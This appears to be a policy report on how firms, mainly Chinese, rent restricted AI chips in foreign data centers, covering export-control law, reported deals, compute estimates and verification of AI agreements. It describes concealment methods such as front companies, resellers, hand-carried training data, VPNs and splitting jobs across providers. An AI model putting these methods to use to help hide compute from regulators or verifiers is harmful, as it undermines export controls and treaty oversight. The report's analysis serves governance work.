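# Foreign-hosted clusters and shell companies as routes to concealed AI compute

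## What does it mean to conceal AI compute in another country?

A foreign-hosted cluster is a large group of AI chips located in one country that does computing for a company or government in another. Most such arrangements are open and ordinary. Technology companies build data centers abroad, and AI developers rent capacity where they can get it. But these arrangements can also conceal who is computing, and how much, when the records connecting the chips to the party benefiting from them are false, missing, or spread across so many companies and countries that no single authority can make the connection. So far, this has mattered mainly for US export controls, which have restricted the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. It would also matter for any international agreement under which states report their AI computing power.

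Compute is processing power. Most compute for AI comes from accelerators, which are processors built to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 and the later B200. Developers network thousands of accelerators into a cluster to work together on one job, and house the cluster in a data center. The host state is the country where the data center is located. The sponsor is the firm or state that benefits from the computing, wherever the chips are.

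### Why governments count chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute, and only compute is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that this makes compute the easiest of the three to govern. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and no government can recall the copies. A chip can do only a limited amount of computation, and two customers cannot use it at the same time. Large numbers of chips are hard to overlook, since 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts (MW), not counting storage, networking and cooling. Very few factories can also make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, lists three producers of the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need and only one producer, ASML, of the lithography machines used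 to make the most advanced circuits.

Chips of different types can be counted together by converting them to a common unit. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, converts chips to H100-equivalents in its working notes, *Methodology*, by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. US regulators use total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the operation. For an H100 that is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800.

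Sastry and colleagues point out that the only ways to use an accelerator are to possess it or to rent it from someone who does. A renter uses it remotely, sending data and instructions and receiving results over a network. An export rule that blocks shipments of chips into a country therefore does not by itself stop customers there from computing on chips located elsewhere.

### The layers of a data center

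A single data center often involves several businesses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had to allow for this in a licensing rule it wrote in January 2025 and has since mostly rescinded. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* recognizes that one party may own the data center, another guard it, another own the computing hardware, another secure the software, and another use the compute.

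A foreign-hosted cluster can have seven layers. The first is the land and building, which may belong to a property developer or an investment fund. The second is power, which comes from a utility or an on-site plant. The third is the servers and the accelerators inside them. The landlord may own these, but in colocation the landlord rents out only space, electricity and cooling, and customers bring their own machines. The fourth is the cloud software, which admits users, divides the cluster among them and meters their use; the company running it is the cloud provider. The fifth is a reseller, which may buy capacity from the provider and sell it on. The sixth is the tenant, the company that holds the account and pays the bill. The seventh is the end user, whose staff run jobs on the chips. The tenant and end user are usually the same firm, but a tenant can open an account on someone else's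 behalf.

Long chains of this kind are normal, so a difference between the owner of the chips and their user is not evidence of concealment. Microsoft rents some of its compute from "neoclouds", newer and smaller cloud firms that specialize in AI, and rents it out again to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, by the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), yet both OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

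Each company in the chain has owners too. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if someone else is named on the register. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the ownership chain, and US chip rules depend on where it has its headquarters. A shell company has little or no business of its own and exists to hold assets or sign contracts for others. This form, too, is common and innocent. Epoch AI notes that technology companies often share ownership of a data center with its developer or outside investors through a joint venture or a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists for a single project. Some of xAI's data centers have owners of this kind.

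### What foreign hosting hides

A sponsor might want to hide where its chips are, who owns them, who uses them, or what they are used for. Moving the chips abroad does little to hide where they are, because a large AI data center needs the same equipment in any country. Epoch AI finds such sites in satellite images by looking for cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings by their similarity to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, since the database overrepresents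 the largest sites and those in the United States.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect clusters only above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. The cooling plant of a cluster a tenth that size resembles a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100-equivalents fit into a 12-meter container. "In plain view" therefore describes clusters that could train a leading model, but not every smaller one. They acknowledge that this threshold rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller clusters.

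Ownership is harder to see. Using Epoch AI's figures, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips in the world, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. However, Epoch AI's ownership data do not record which country the chips are in. Analysts thus know where some data centers are and who owns some of the chips, but they can rarely match the two. For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) searched public sources for data center projects outside the United States and found 775. They could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which made up 36% of the total investment. Their search ended in 2024 and included planned projects, so many of the operators may be missing because of thin reporting rather than secrecy.

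The user is even harder to identify. Epoch AI concedes that even a perfect analysis of a site sometimes leaves open who computes there and on what share of the chips, because the contracts are often secret from outsiders. The cloud provider, however, has to know whom to bill. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that providers already hold billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. From these a provider could probably distinguish training a large model from inference (running a finished one) and work out how much compute the job used. It could not tell what data went into the training without access to the customer's code and files. Purpose is therefore the hardest of the four to discover. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) adds that providers generally say they do not monitor what their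 customers run, although they have the technical means.

### Three arrangements and the names they leave behind

In a hypothetical case, Alder, an AI developer in state A, wants to use 16,000 accelerators. Birch, a cloud company in state B, runs a data center there. Cedar, a holding company in state C, owns all of Birch's shares, and no public register lists Cedar's own shareholders.

Alder can rent computing power from Birch, which has bought the chips for its own business. Alder pays by the hour or under a contract of several years. Before opening the account, Birch may run a know-your-customer check to establish who Alder is, who owns it and what it will do with the service. To hide its identity, Alder can rent through a reseller or a shell company. Tan mentions that a customer can also spread one training job over several data centers, so that no provider sees the job's full size, and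 use a virtual private network to hide where it is connecting from.

Alder can also set up a subsidiary in state B, which buys the servers and either builds a data center or leases colocation space, perhaps from Birch. Alder then owns the chips through a company that may or may not share its name. This arrangement is less disguised on paper, but fewer outsiders know what happens inside the data center. A colocation landlord can count racks and read the electricity meter, but it does not run the cloud software, so the records of who used the chips stay within Alder's group.

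Alternatively, a front company buys the chips, acting for Alder while presenting itself as an independent business. Alder might finance it with a loan or by paying years of rent in advance. Suppose Cedar was such a front from the beginning and founded Birch with Alder's money. The servers, building and contracts could look exactly as they do in the honest version, because a front company and a genuine cloud company with one very large customer produce much the same paperwork. The two differ in who put up the capital, who bears the loss if the customer leaves, and who can dismiss the directors, but invoices and company registers need not show any of this.

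| Arrangement | Name on the invoice for the chips | Names in state B's company register | Name on the customer account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting from a foreign-owned cloud | Birch | Birch, with Cedar as shareholder | Alder, or a reseller or shell company acting for it |
| Own foreign subsidiary | The subsidiary | The subsidiary, with Alder or an intermediate company as shareholder | No cloud account; the subsidiary signs any colocation lease |
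| Front company | The front company, or a firm it owns | The front company or that firm, with a stand-in or a holding company as shareholder | Alder or an affiliate; none if the chips move on |

Even the first column is a simplification. Chipmakers often deliver to a server assembler rather than to the company that will run the servers, as Epoch AI explains, so the chipmaker's records may contain none of these names.

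No single government has access to every part of the arrangement. Richardson and colleagues say that the host state, the state where the operator is headquartered and the users' state can all claim jurisdiction over one data center. In the example, state B can send officials into the building, state C can demand Cedar's shareholder list, and state A can question Alder. A legal claim is also weaker than actual control, which depends on enforcement power, the companies' cooperation and existing treaties.

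### Lawful rental, diversion and undeclared compute

Whether a rental contract is secret does not by itself determine whether it is legal. In lawful rental, Alder computes on Birch's chips and no law that binds either of them forbids it. In May 2026, Tan could still call Chinese firms' rental of US chips abroad perfectly legal. Since November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the new US rule, suppliers have needed a licence for chips that they know will serve a data center providing significant compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.

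Diversion means moving controlled chips to a place, user or use that the export rules forbid. If Birch tells its supplier that the servers will stay in state B and then ships them to Alder in state A, against the terms of export, that is diversion. It is also diversion if Birch passes them to a company on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties to whom no one may supply controlled goods without a licence. Officials look for diversion with end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that exported goods are being used where and how the buyer said they would be. A visit can reveal that servers are missing, but it reveals much less about who has been logging in to the servers that are there. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips smuggled into China as its own category, and excludes compute that Chinese firms rent offshore from its Chinese total.

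Undeclared compute consists of chips or clusters that a state has promised to report under an agreement but has not reported. If state A has agreed to declare all the compute its companies use and leaves out the cluster Alder rents from Birch, that cluster is undeclared, even though every chip was lawfully sold and stands in a building that anyone can photograph. If the agreement instead requires each state to report only the chips on its own soil, state B must report Alder's cluster, and state A has broken no promise by leaving it out. Smuggled chips are not undeclared if the state that smuggled them in reports them all to the verifier.

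All three arrangements would matter to a verifier, the body that checks whether states keep such an agreement, because it can monitor only the compute it knows about. In the scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten analyze, states' own declarations bring most existing chips under supervision, and the search for hidden capacity is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as violations require less compute. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) also treats detecting undeclared facilities, or "dark compute", as a critical challenge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) collects remedies that include satellite images, inspections of suspect sites and documents from data center suppliers, which serve mainly to find unreported buildings. But a cluster abroad may stand in a well-known building that its host reports as ordinary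 commercial capacity, while the sponsor omits it from its own declaration. The verifier then needs company registers, customer accounts and shipping records to trace the compute to its sponsor. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly leave legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles out of their analysis. Export control investigators have already had to work through such records, against firms with a strong motive to obscure them.

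## How have firms obtained computing power abroad since 2023, and how much?

Journalists have uncovered most of the known cases. Nearly all involve Chinese companies using a foreign provider to rent chips that they could not lawfully import. Reporters usually found no breach of the US rules in force at the time. Over three years, the deals grew from rented time on other firms' older chips to a planned cluster of 36,000 B200s. Two public estimates from the first half of 2026 put Chinese firms' total rented compute at around 670,000 and 1 million H100-equivalents, but both could be far off.

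### The first reports of renting

In March 2023, five months after the first US chip controls, the Financial Times reported that blacklisted Chinese companies were renting chips they could no longer buy. One was iFlytek, a state-backed voice recognition company that the US had blacklisted in 2019. Two employees said that iFlytek rented access to Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*. ForkLog's *Media: Chinese AI firms sidestep export controls via cloud computing* reports that the employees called renting expensive but workable. They described training on other companies' clusters, which may have been in China, so the case is better evidence of renting than of foreign hosting.

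US cloud companies offered foreign hosting openly. Osawa and Holmes report in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft were willing to rent Nvidia chips in data centers outside China to Chinese companies, including start-ups. Chinese firms could even use the chips inside the United States, and Gardizy describes in *China's Nvidia Loophole* how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, did so. Tan suspects that Chinese companies still prefer third countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home.

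At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities also sought restricted US technology through clouds in third countries, according to Tan. This count doesn't establish whether they got access or how much computing they obtained. At the smallest scale, Zuhair, in *Chinese Engineers Reportedly Accessing NVIDIA's High-End AI Chips*, described engineers using decentralized rental services, platforms where many separate owners lease out their machines. Such renters would be very hard to find, but they would also struggle to assemble a large training cluster this way.

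### Training in Malaysia and Singapore

In March 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data. The Wall Street Journal first reported the trip that June. The engineers' company had rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data center, according to Asia Times. That would be about 2,400 chips if each server held eight, a common configuration. The engineers planned to take the finished models back to China, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Neither Asia Times nor Fortune names the company. The Journal found no apparent breach of any law, though Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking.

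Sending a large model's training data to a distant cluster normally leaves traces on a network. These engineers carried the data by hand, so no network operator could have noticed the transfer. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data center developer GDS, told Asia Times that the general method is for a company to export its data, train the model abroad and import the result.

By November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their main language models, Qwen and Doubao, at least partly in data centers in Singapore and Malaysia leased from non-Chinese operators, the Financial Times reported. Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*, gives no chip count or price. The newspaper's unnamed sources said that offshore training had increased steadily since April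 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A Singapore data center operator explained that cutting-edge models need the best chips and said "it's all legally compliant," in a passage reproduced in OODA Loop's *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*.

Accounts of the same report differ on which chips the companies used. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) mentions H20s, while Tom's Hardware refers to high-end processors. The Tom's Hardware account fits the operator's explanation better, because a company looking for the best chips would have little reason to go abroad for H20s.

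Chinese firms moved only part of their AI work abroad. According to Tom's Hardware, they must do any further training on Chinese users' data in China because private data may not leave the country. They also run many of their finished models on Chinese chips. A developer's domestic data centers therefore give little indication of where it trained its models or how much compute it used. DeepSeek, a prominent developer, kept its training in China too, using Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before the US ban.

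### INF Tech in Indonesia and Tencent's Japanese supplier

Also in November 2025, the Wall Street Journal traced one deal from the server vendor to the user. Aivres, which assembles servers with Nvidia chips, sold 32 racks to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Each rack held 72 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for a total of 2,304. Aivres had found a customer for Indosat before the purchase, according to 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. The customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that, Tan writes, used the chips to train AI for finance and science. Its founder, Qi Yuan, also heads the AI institute at Fudan University, and the university reportedly sent representatives to the negotiations.

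Indosat is a real telecommunications company, not a front, as Cedar might be in the earlier example. But it bought these racks in its own name with a particular foreign user, INF Tech, in mind. The vendor knew who the user was because it had matched the two companies. An investigator who only asked Nvidia for its customers, or only looked up Indosat in the Indonesian company register, would have found nothing unusual.

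In December 2025 Tencent agreed to a larger deal with Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. Tan puts it at $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or $80,000 per chip. Indosat had paid about $43,000 per chip for its racks, but Tencent's rental price also covers the building, electricity and staff, and probably a profit. Even so, the figures suggest that one long contract can pay for the hardware outright. Tan adds that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years, which could be most of a chip's useful life. The customer then gets most of the benefit of the chips, while the provider carries the legal risks of owning them.

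### ByteDance and Aolani

The largest deal with a published chip count became public in March 2026. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, with roughly 36,000 B200 chips. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that Aolani would buy the servers from Aivres, which had also supplied Indosat, and that the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani had previously owned only about $100 million of hardware, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026). The Decoder reported that ByteDance was also discussing capacity in Indonesia.

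Nvidia did not object to the arrangement. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports Nvidia's position that ByteDance may lawfully use such a cluster as long as the builder complies with US export controls. Nvidia told Zuhair, for *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance*, that the rules allow clouds outside controlled countries "by design", and that its finance and compliance staff clear every cloud partner before that partner receives any products. If so, Nvidia had examined and approved Aolani, and it may know a good deal about such arrangements that is not in any public register.

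These accounts all rely on one newspaper report, so their agreement adds little evidence. Aolani's later announcements are a better check. In September 2026 it said it would install 22,000 more Nvidia chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing its total to more than 48,000, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA to Expand AI Factory Infrastructure Across Southeast Asia* (2026). Subtracting the new chips leaves about 26,000, which is 10,000 fewer than the 36,000 reported for the ByteDance cluster, so the reported figure is best read as a plan. Aolani may have scaled down or delayed the project, or the 22,000 new chips may include part of it.

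Aolani had committed to about 80 MW in Malaysia in 2026, which would have been enough for 500 racks of this type. Each draws about 120 kilowatts, so together they need around 60 MW before cooling. Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) reports that Aolani has since signed letters of intent for another 500 MW, to start operating from the second half of 2027. Aolani described the future users only as "global hyperscalers and AI-native companies" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud and internet companies). The announcement gave the location, size and operator, but not the sponsor.

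### ByteDance in Norway and the large clusters in Johor

The evidence for one case, in Norway, comes from company filings. Nscale, a British neocloud, gave ByteDance access to more than 2,000 B200s at a Norwegian data center. Its contract was with Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). Spring accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. When Nscale filed for a US stock market listing, it did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer, so readers had to know who owned Spring to identify ByteDance.

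Nscale's Chinese business may be much larger than the Norwegian contract. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (December 1, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that the customers include ByteDance and Tencent, and that Tencent will use 6,000 GB300s, a later Blackwell chip, in Indonesia. AIAIAI.FYI labels the story a rumor and checked it against one source, so these numbers are less reliable than those from the filings.

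ByteDance's largest foreign capacity is probably in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. According to SemiAnalysis' *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, ByteDance's partnership with the US cloud company Oracle has made Johor the world's second largest AI hub. There is no public chip count for the partnership comparable to the INF Tech figure. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that one Johor campus has 584,000 H100-equivalents and 473 MW of power for the computers, but lists the owner of the chips as unknown. DayOne, the data center company, began as the international arm of GDS, which according to Asia Times still holds 25% of it, but this does not identify the campus's tenant.

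ByteDance is also expanding through its own project. In 2026, Thailand approved a TikTok plan to add servers there, with a total investment of $24.8 billion, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). That sum does not measure AI training capacity. Chen Jingwei, a data center expert, told Yicai Global that Chinese internet companies built in Southeast Asia both to serve local online shopping and to get around the chip ban.

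In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Days later the enforcement arm of BIS began to list the countries where Chinese firms use restricted chips remotely, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*. Such remote use was lawful at the time, unlike diverting chips. Outsiders cannot compare the accusation with the other cases without the Thai party's name or a chip count.

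The table lists the rentals for which the sponsor, the provider or the number of chips is known. This report discusses Alibaba's use of chips in Malaysia through the Singaporean company Megaspeed later.

| Reported | Sponsor | Provider and host state | Chips | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | iFlytek | Unnamed | A100s, number unknown | Unknown | Two employees |
| June 2025 | Unnamed Chinese company | Unnamed data center, Malaysia | About 300 servers | Unknown | Wall Street Journal report |
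| November 2025 | Alibaba and ByteDance | Non-Chinese operators, Singapore and Malaysia | Unknown | Unknown | Unnamed people and an operator |
| November 2025 | INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | 2,304 Blackwells | About $100 million for the racks | Unnamed people |
| December 2025 | Tencent | Datasection, a Japanese company | 15,000 B200s | $1.2 billion contract | Account in Tan |
| March 2026 | ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s planned | Over $2.5 billion for the hardware | Unnamed people; Nvidia's comments |
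| September 2026 | ByteDance, through Spring | Nscale, Norway | Over 2,000 B200s | 73% of Nscale's 2025 revenue | Company filings |
| December 2026 | Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s planned | Part of about $3 billion in leases | Unnamed people, second-hand |

All the sponsors in the table are Chinese, and most are private companies. The state's role is mainly indirect, as with Fudan University's part in the INF Tech negotiations. A university with deep ties to the Chinese military obtained H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US blacklist, but procurement records show that it bought the chips rather than renting them abroad. Reporters and US officials have concentrated on China, so their findings don't establish whether companies or agencies in Russia, Iran or elsewhere rent chips in the same way. The US rule of January 2025 placed Russia and Iran in the same high-risk tier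 as China, but it doesn't document any particular cluster.

### The rush before the new rule

Chinese demand for foreign capacity was still rising in November 2026. Three people told Reuters that Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia chips abroad because they expected Washington to restrict remote access (*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). A major cloud provider was discussing whether to reserve capacity, and smaller AI developers were considering approaching large providers in Southeast Asia.

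The new US rule came a week later. Nvidia then told server makers, including Dell and Supermicro, that it would temporarily stop shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to an industry insider who spoke to Yicai. Lenders delayed a loan extension for a company with a Malaysian data center and many Chinese clients. By December 2, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to four people cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). The rule may therefore have changed the market since the estimates from earlier in 2026, although chips already installed abroad can keep running.

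### What could 36,000 B200s train?

The amount of computation in a training run is the number of chips, multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common format for training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so 35% is a reasonable assumption for utilization. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds. For the cluster that ByteDance reportedly planned, this gives:

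36,000 × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 operations

The result is not very sensitive to the assumptions. It ranges from 1.6 × 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^26 with utilization between 25% and 45%. Training with 8-bit numbers could at most double it, and running the cluster for a year instead of 90 days would multiply it by four.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, released in July 2025. In 90 days, the cluster could do ten times the training computation of GPT-4, or a little under half that of Grok 4. The largest runs of late 2026 are probably bigger, because leading developers have many more chips. By Epoch AI's conversion, the cluster's 36,000 B200s equal about 82,000 H100s, or about 5% of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI could use at the end of 2025. The cluster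 could train a very capable model, but ByteDance would need more chips or more time to match the largest runs.

By the same arithmetic, INF Tech's 2,300 chips could perform about 1.4 × 10^25 operations in 90 days and match the estimate for GPT-4's training in a little over four months. Tan writes that these chips could fine-tune (adapt) an existing frontier model, but that training a new one would take orders of magnitude more. That is true of today's largest models, but an agreement that limited models at GPT-4's level would have to find clusters of 2,000 chips as well as clusters of 36,000. A smaller cluster can complete a large training run if its sponsor is willing to wait and nobody discovers it in the meantime.

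These figures are upper limits on what one project could use, because companies normally divide a cluster among experiments, training and serving customers. The Journal reported that ByteDance wanted its Malaysian chips for research and development in general.

### How much compute do Chinese firms rent in total?

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, gives a median estimate of about 1.03 million H100-equivalents used by Chinese customers abroad, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. No provider publishes the share of its chips that Chinese customers use, and all four major American cloud companies declined to give the author this figure. He instead listed known and suspected projects, such as the ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, and gave each a range of possible sizes. He added similar ranges for American, European and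 other Asian data centers, based on tender documents and other reports, and a multiplier for undiscovered deals. The estimate comes from a simulation that drew values from these ranges many times and added them up.

By ChinaTalk's estimates, renting abroad is the largest single source of compute for Chinese firms. It puts chips made in China at 904,000 H100-equivalents, lawful imports at over 460,000 and smuggled chips at about 452,000. Rentals make up more than a third of the total of about 2.8 million, though ChinaTalk calls the rental figure the most uncertain of the four.

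A companion ChinaTalk article, also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, started instead from the computing that Chinese AI services need and also reached about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The agreement may be partly luck, because the second method depends on the share of all Chinese chips that are working at a given moment. The article assumed 20%, within a plausible range of 10% to 30%, and calculated that each percentage point changes the estimate by about 186,000. Matching totals would also be little evidence of how much of the compute was abroad.

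*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the compute Chinese firms rent. The upper bound starts from about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services left 16 million, removing what US frontier developers use left 11 million, and adjusting for smaller buyers left about 9 million available to rent. This bound assumes that Chinese firms rented every available chip, which is implausible. The lower bound, 670,000, comes from investigative reports of actual rentals. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound if those reports are accurate.

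King's lower bound falls within ChinaTalk's range, but both estimates draw on much the same news reports, so the second does little to confirm the first. A sum of news reports is also not a strict minimum, because some reports describe chips that a provider had only planned to install, as in the Aolani case.

The named deals make up a small part of either total. INF Tech's, Tencent's and ByteDance's chips in the table come to about 61,000 Blackwells, including all the planned ones. At 2.3 to 2.5 H100-equivalents each, they amount to roughly 140,000 to 155,000, less than a quarter of King's lower bound and about 15% of ChinaTalk's median. Most of the estimated compute must therefore be at sites with no published chip count for a named customer. The DayOne campus is one such site, and if a Chinese company used all of it, it could alone account for more than half of ChinaTalk's median. If none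 of it served Chinese customers, the median might be much too high.

Latency, the delay in sending data between China and the data center, seems unlikely to keep Chinese firms from using rented chips for large training runs if the chips are in one building, though ChinaTalk cites it as a reason for doubt. During training, the chips must exchange data with each other very quickly, but the developer can send instructions from far away or bring the data in person, as the engineers in Malaysia did. Latency would be a serious obstacle only if a single run were split between distant sites. China's restrictions on exporting private data are a more plausible limit, but Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their main models abroad despite them.

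Counts of chips by owner or location leave out the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI chips by computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the share of AI compute since 2022 that ended up in China at about 10%, including chips made there. ChinaTalk's median estimate for rentals would add compute equal to about 5% of the world's chips, none of it Chinese-owned or in China. Smuggling may have provided a similar amount. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The ranges for renting and smuggling overlap too much to say with confidence which provided Chinese firms with more compute.

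### Which deals come to light?

Most of the evidence comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. They were more willing to talk because the deals were apparently lawful. The data center operator in Singapore could praise the business to the Financial Times, and Nvidia could defend it in public, without admitting to an offense. A company that uses a front to divert chips has a strong reason to keep quiet, and its employees risk prosecution if they confirm the diversion.

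Large deals are also easier to find. A $2.5 billion purchase involves lenders, server makers, builders and electricity companies, and any of their employees may disclose it. A provider that wants to sell shares has to describe its main customers, which is how Spring appeared in Nscale's documents. If Spring had brought in 2% of Nscale's revenue instead of 73%, Nscale might not have listed it. A private provider renting 1,000 chips to a shell company would not have to publish a description of its main customers.

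Both effects make the known cases unrepresentative of concealed compute. Those cases show that Chinese firms have used foreign clusters on a large scale, but they can't be used to estimate how often sponsors succeed in hiding. The bias may grow because people who once explained these deals to reporters risk more by doing so under the new US rule.

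## When is renting chips abroad legal, and what changed in November 2026?

Until November 19, 2026, US law let a Chinese company rent any amount of computing power abroad. A supplier needed a US licence to sell the same chips to that company, even through a subsidiary in another country. US export law covers the supply of goods, software and technology, and BIS had decided in 2009 that computing power was none of these. A new rule now requires a licence for chips that will provide such companies with more computing power than about 334 B200s, a limit far below the size of the Blackwell deals that reporters have uncovered. Smaller rentals remain lawful. BIS's authority over larger clusters that were already running when the rule took effect is less certain.

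### Why renting was not exporting

The Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on goods with both civilian and military uses, still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. Selling a chip from Malaysia to Indonesia (a "reexport") or changing its user or use within Malaysia (an "in-country transfer") can require a US licence. The regulations also cover many chips that have never been in the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's accelerators, but the foreign direct product rule gives BIS, a US agency, control over foreign-made items that depend on certain US technology. BIS can therefore restrict what a Singaporean company does with servers in Johor.

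No item changes hands when Alder, the AI developer in the earlier example, rents time on Birch's cluster. According to a law firm's briefing, Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS treated software similarly. A company could let foreigners use a program on its US server as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

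This reasoning also explains how iFlytek could rent A100s while it was on the Entity List, which restricts only the supply of items.

### Buying through a subsidiary, from 2023 to 2026

The first chip controls, in October 2022, depended mainly on where the chips were going, so a Chinese company could still buy them through a subsidiary in another country. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this route on November 17, 2023. Since then, suppliers have needed a licence to provide advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, wherever the company operates. Alder's subsidiary in state B therefore needed a licensed supplier, while its neighbour Birch did not. The 2023 rule gave Chinese companies a reason to rent chips bought by foreign providers instead of building their own clusters abroad.

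BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, then moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips out of the section where BIS had put it in 2023, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* explains. The rule would also have divided the world into tiers, required licences for chip exports almost everywhere, and controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. This left suppliers unsure whether the relocated requirement still applied.

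Some apparently guessed that it had. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* relays a claim that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips during the gap. If that is right, the total is comparable to Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, though no one needed to hide these shipments.

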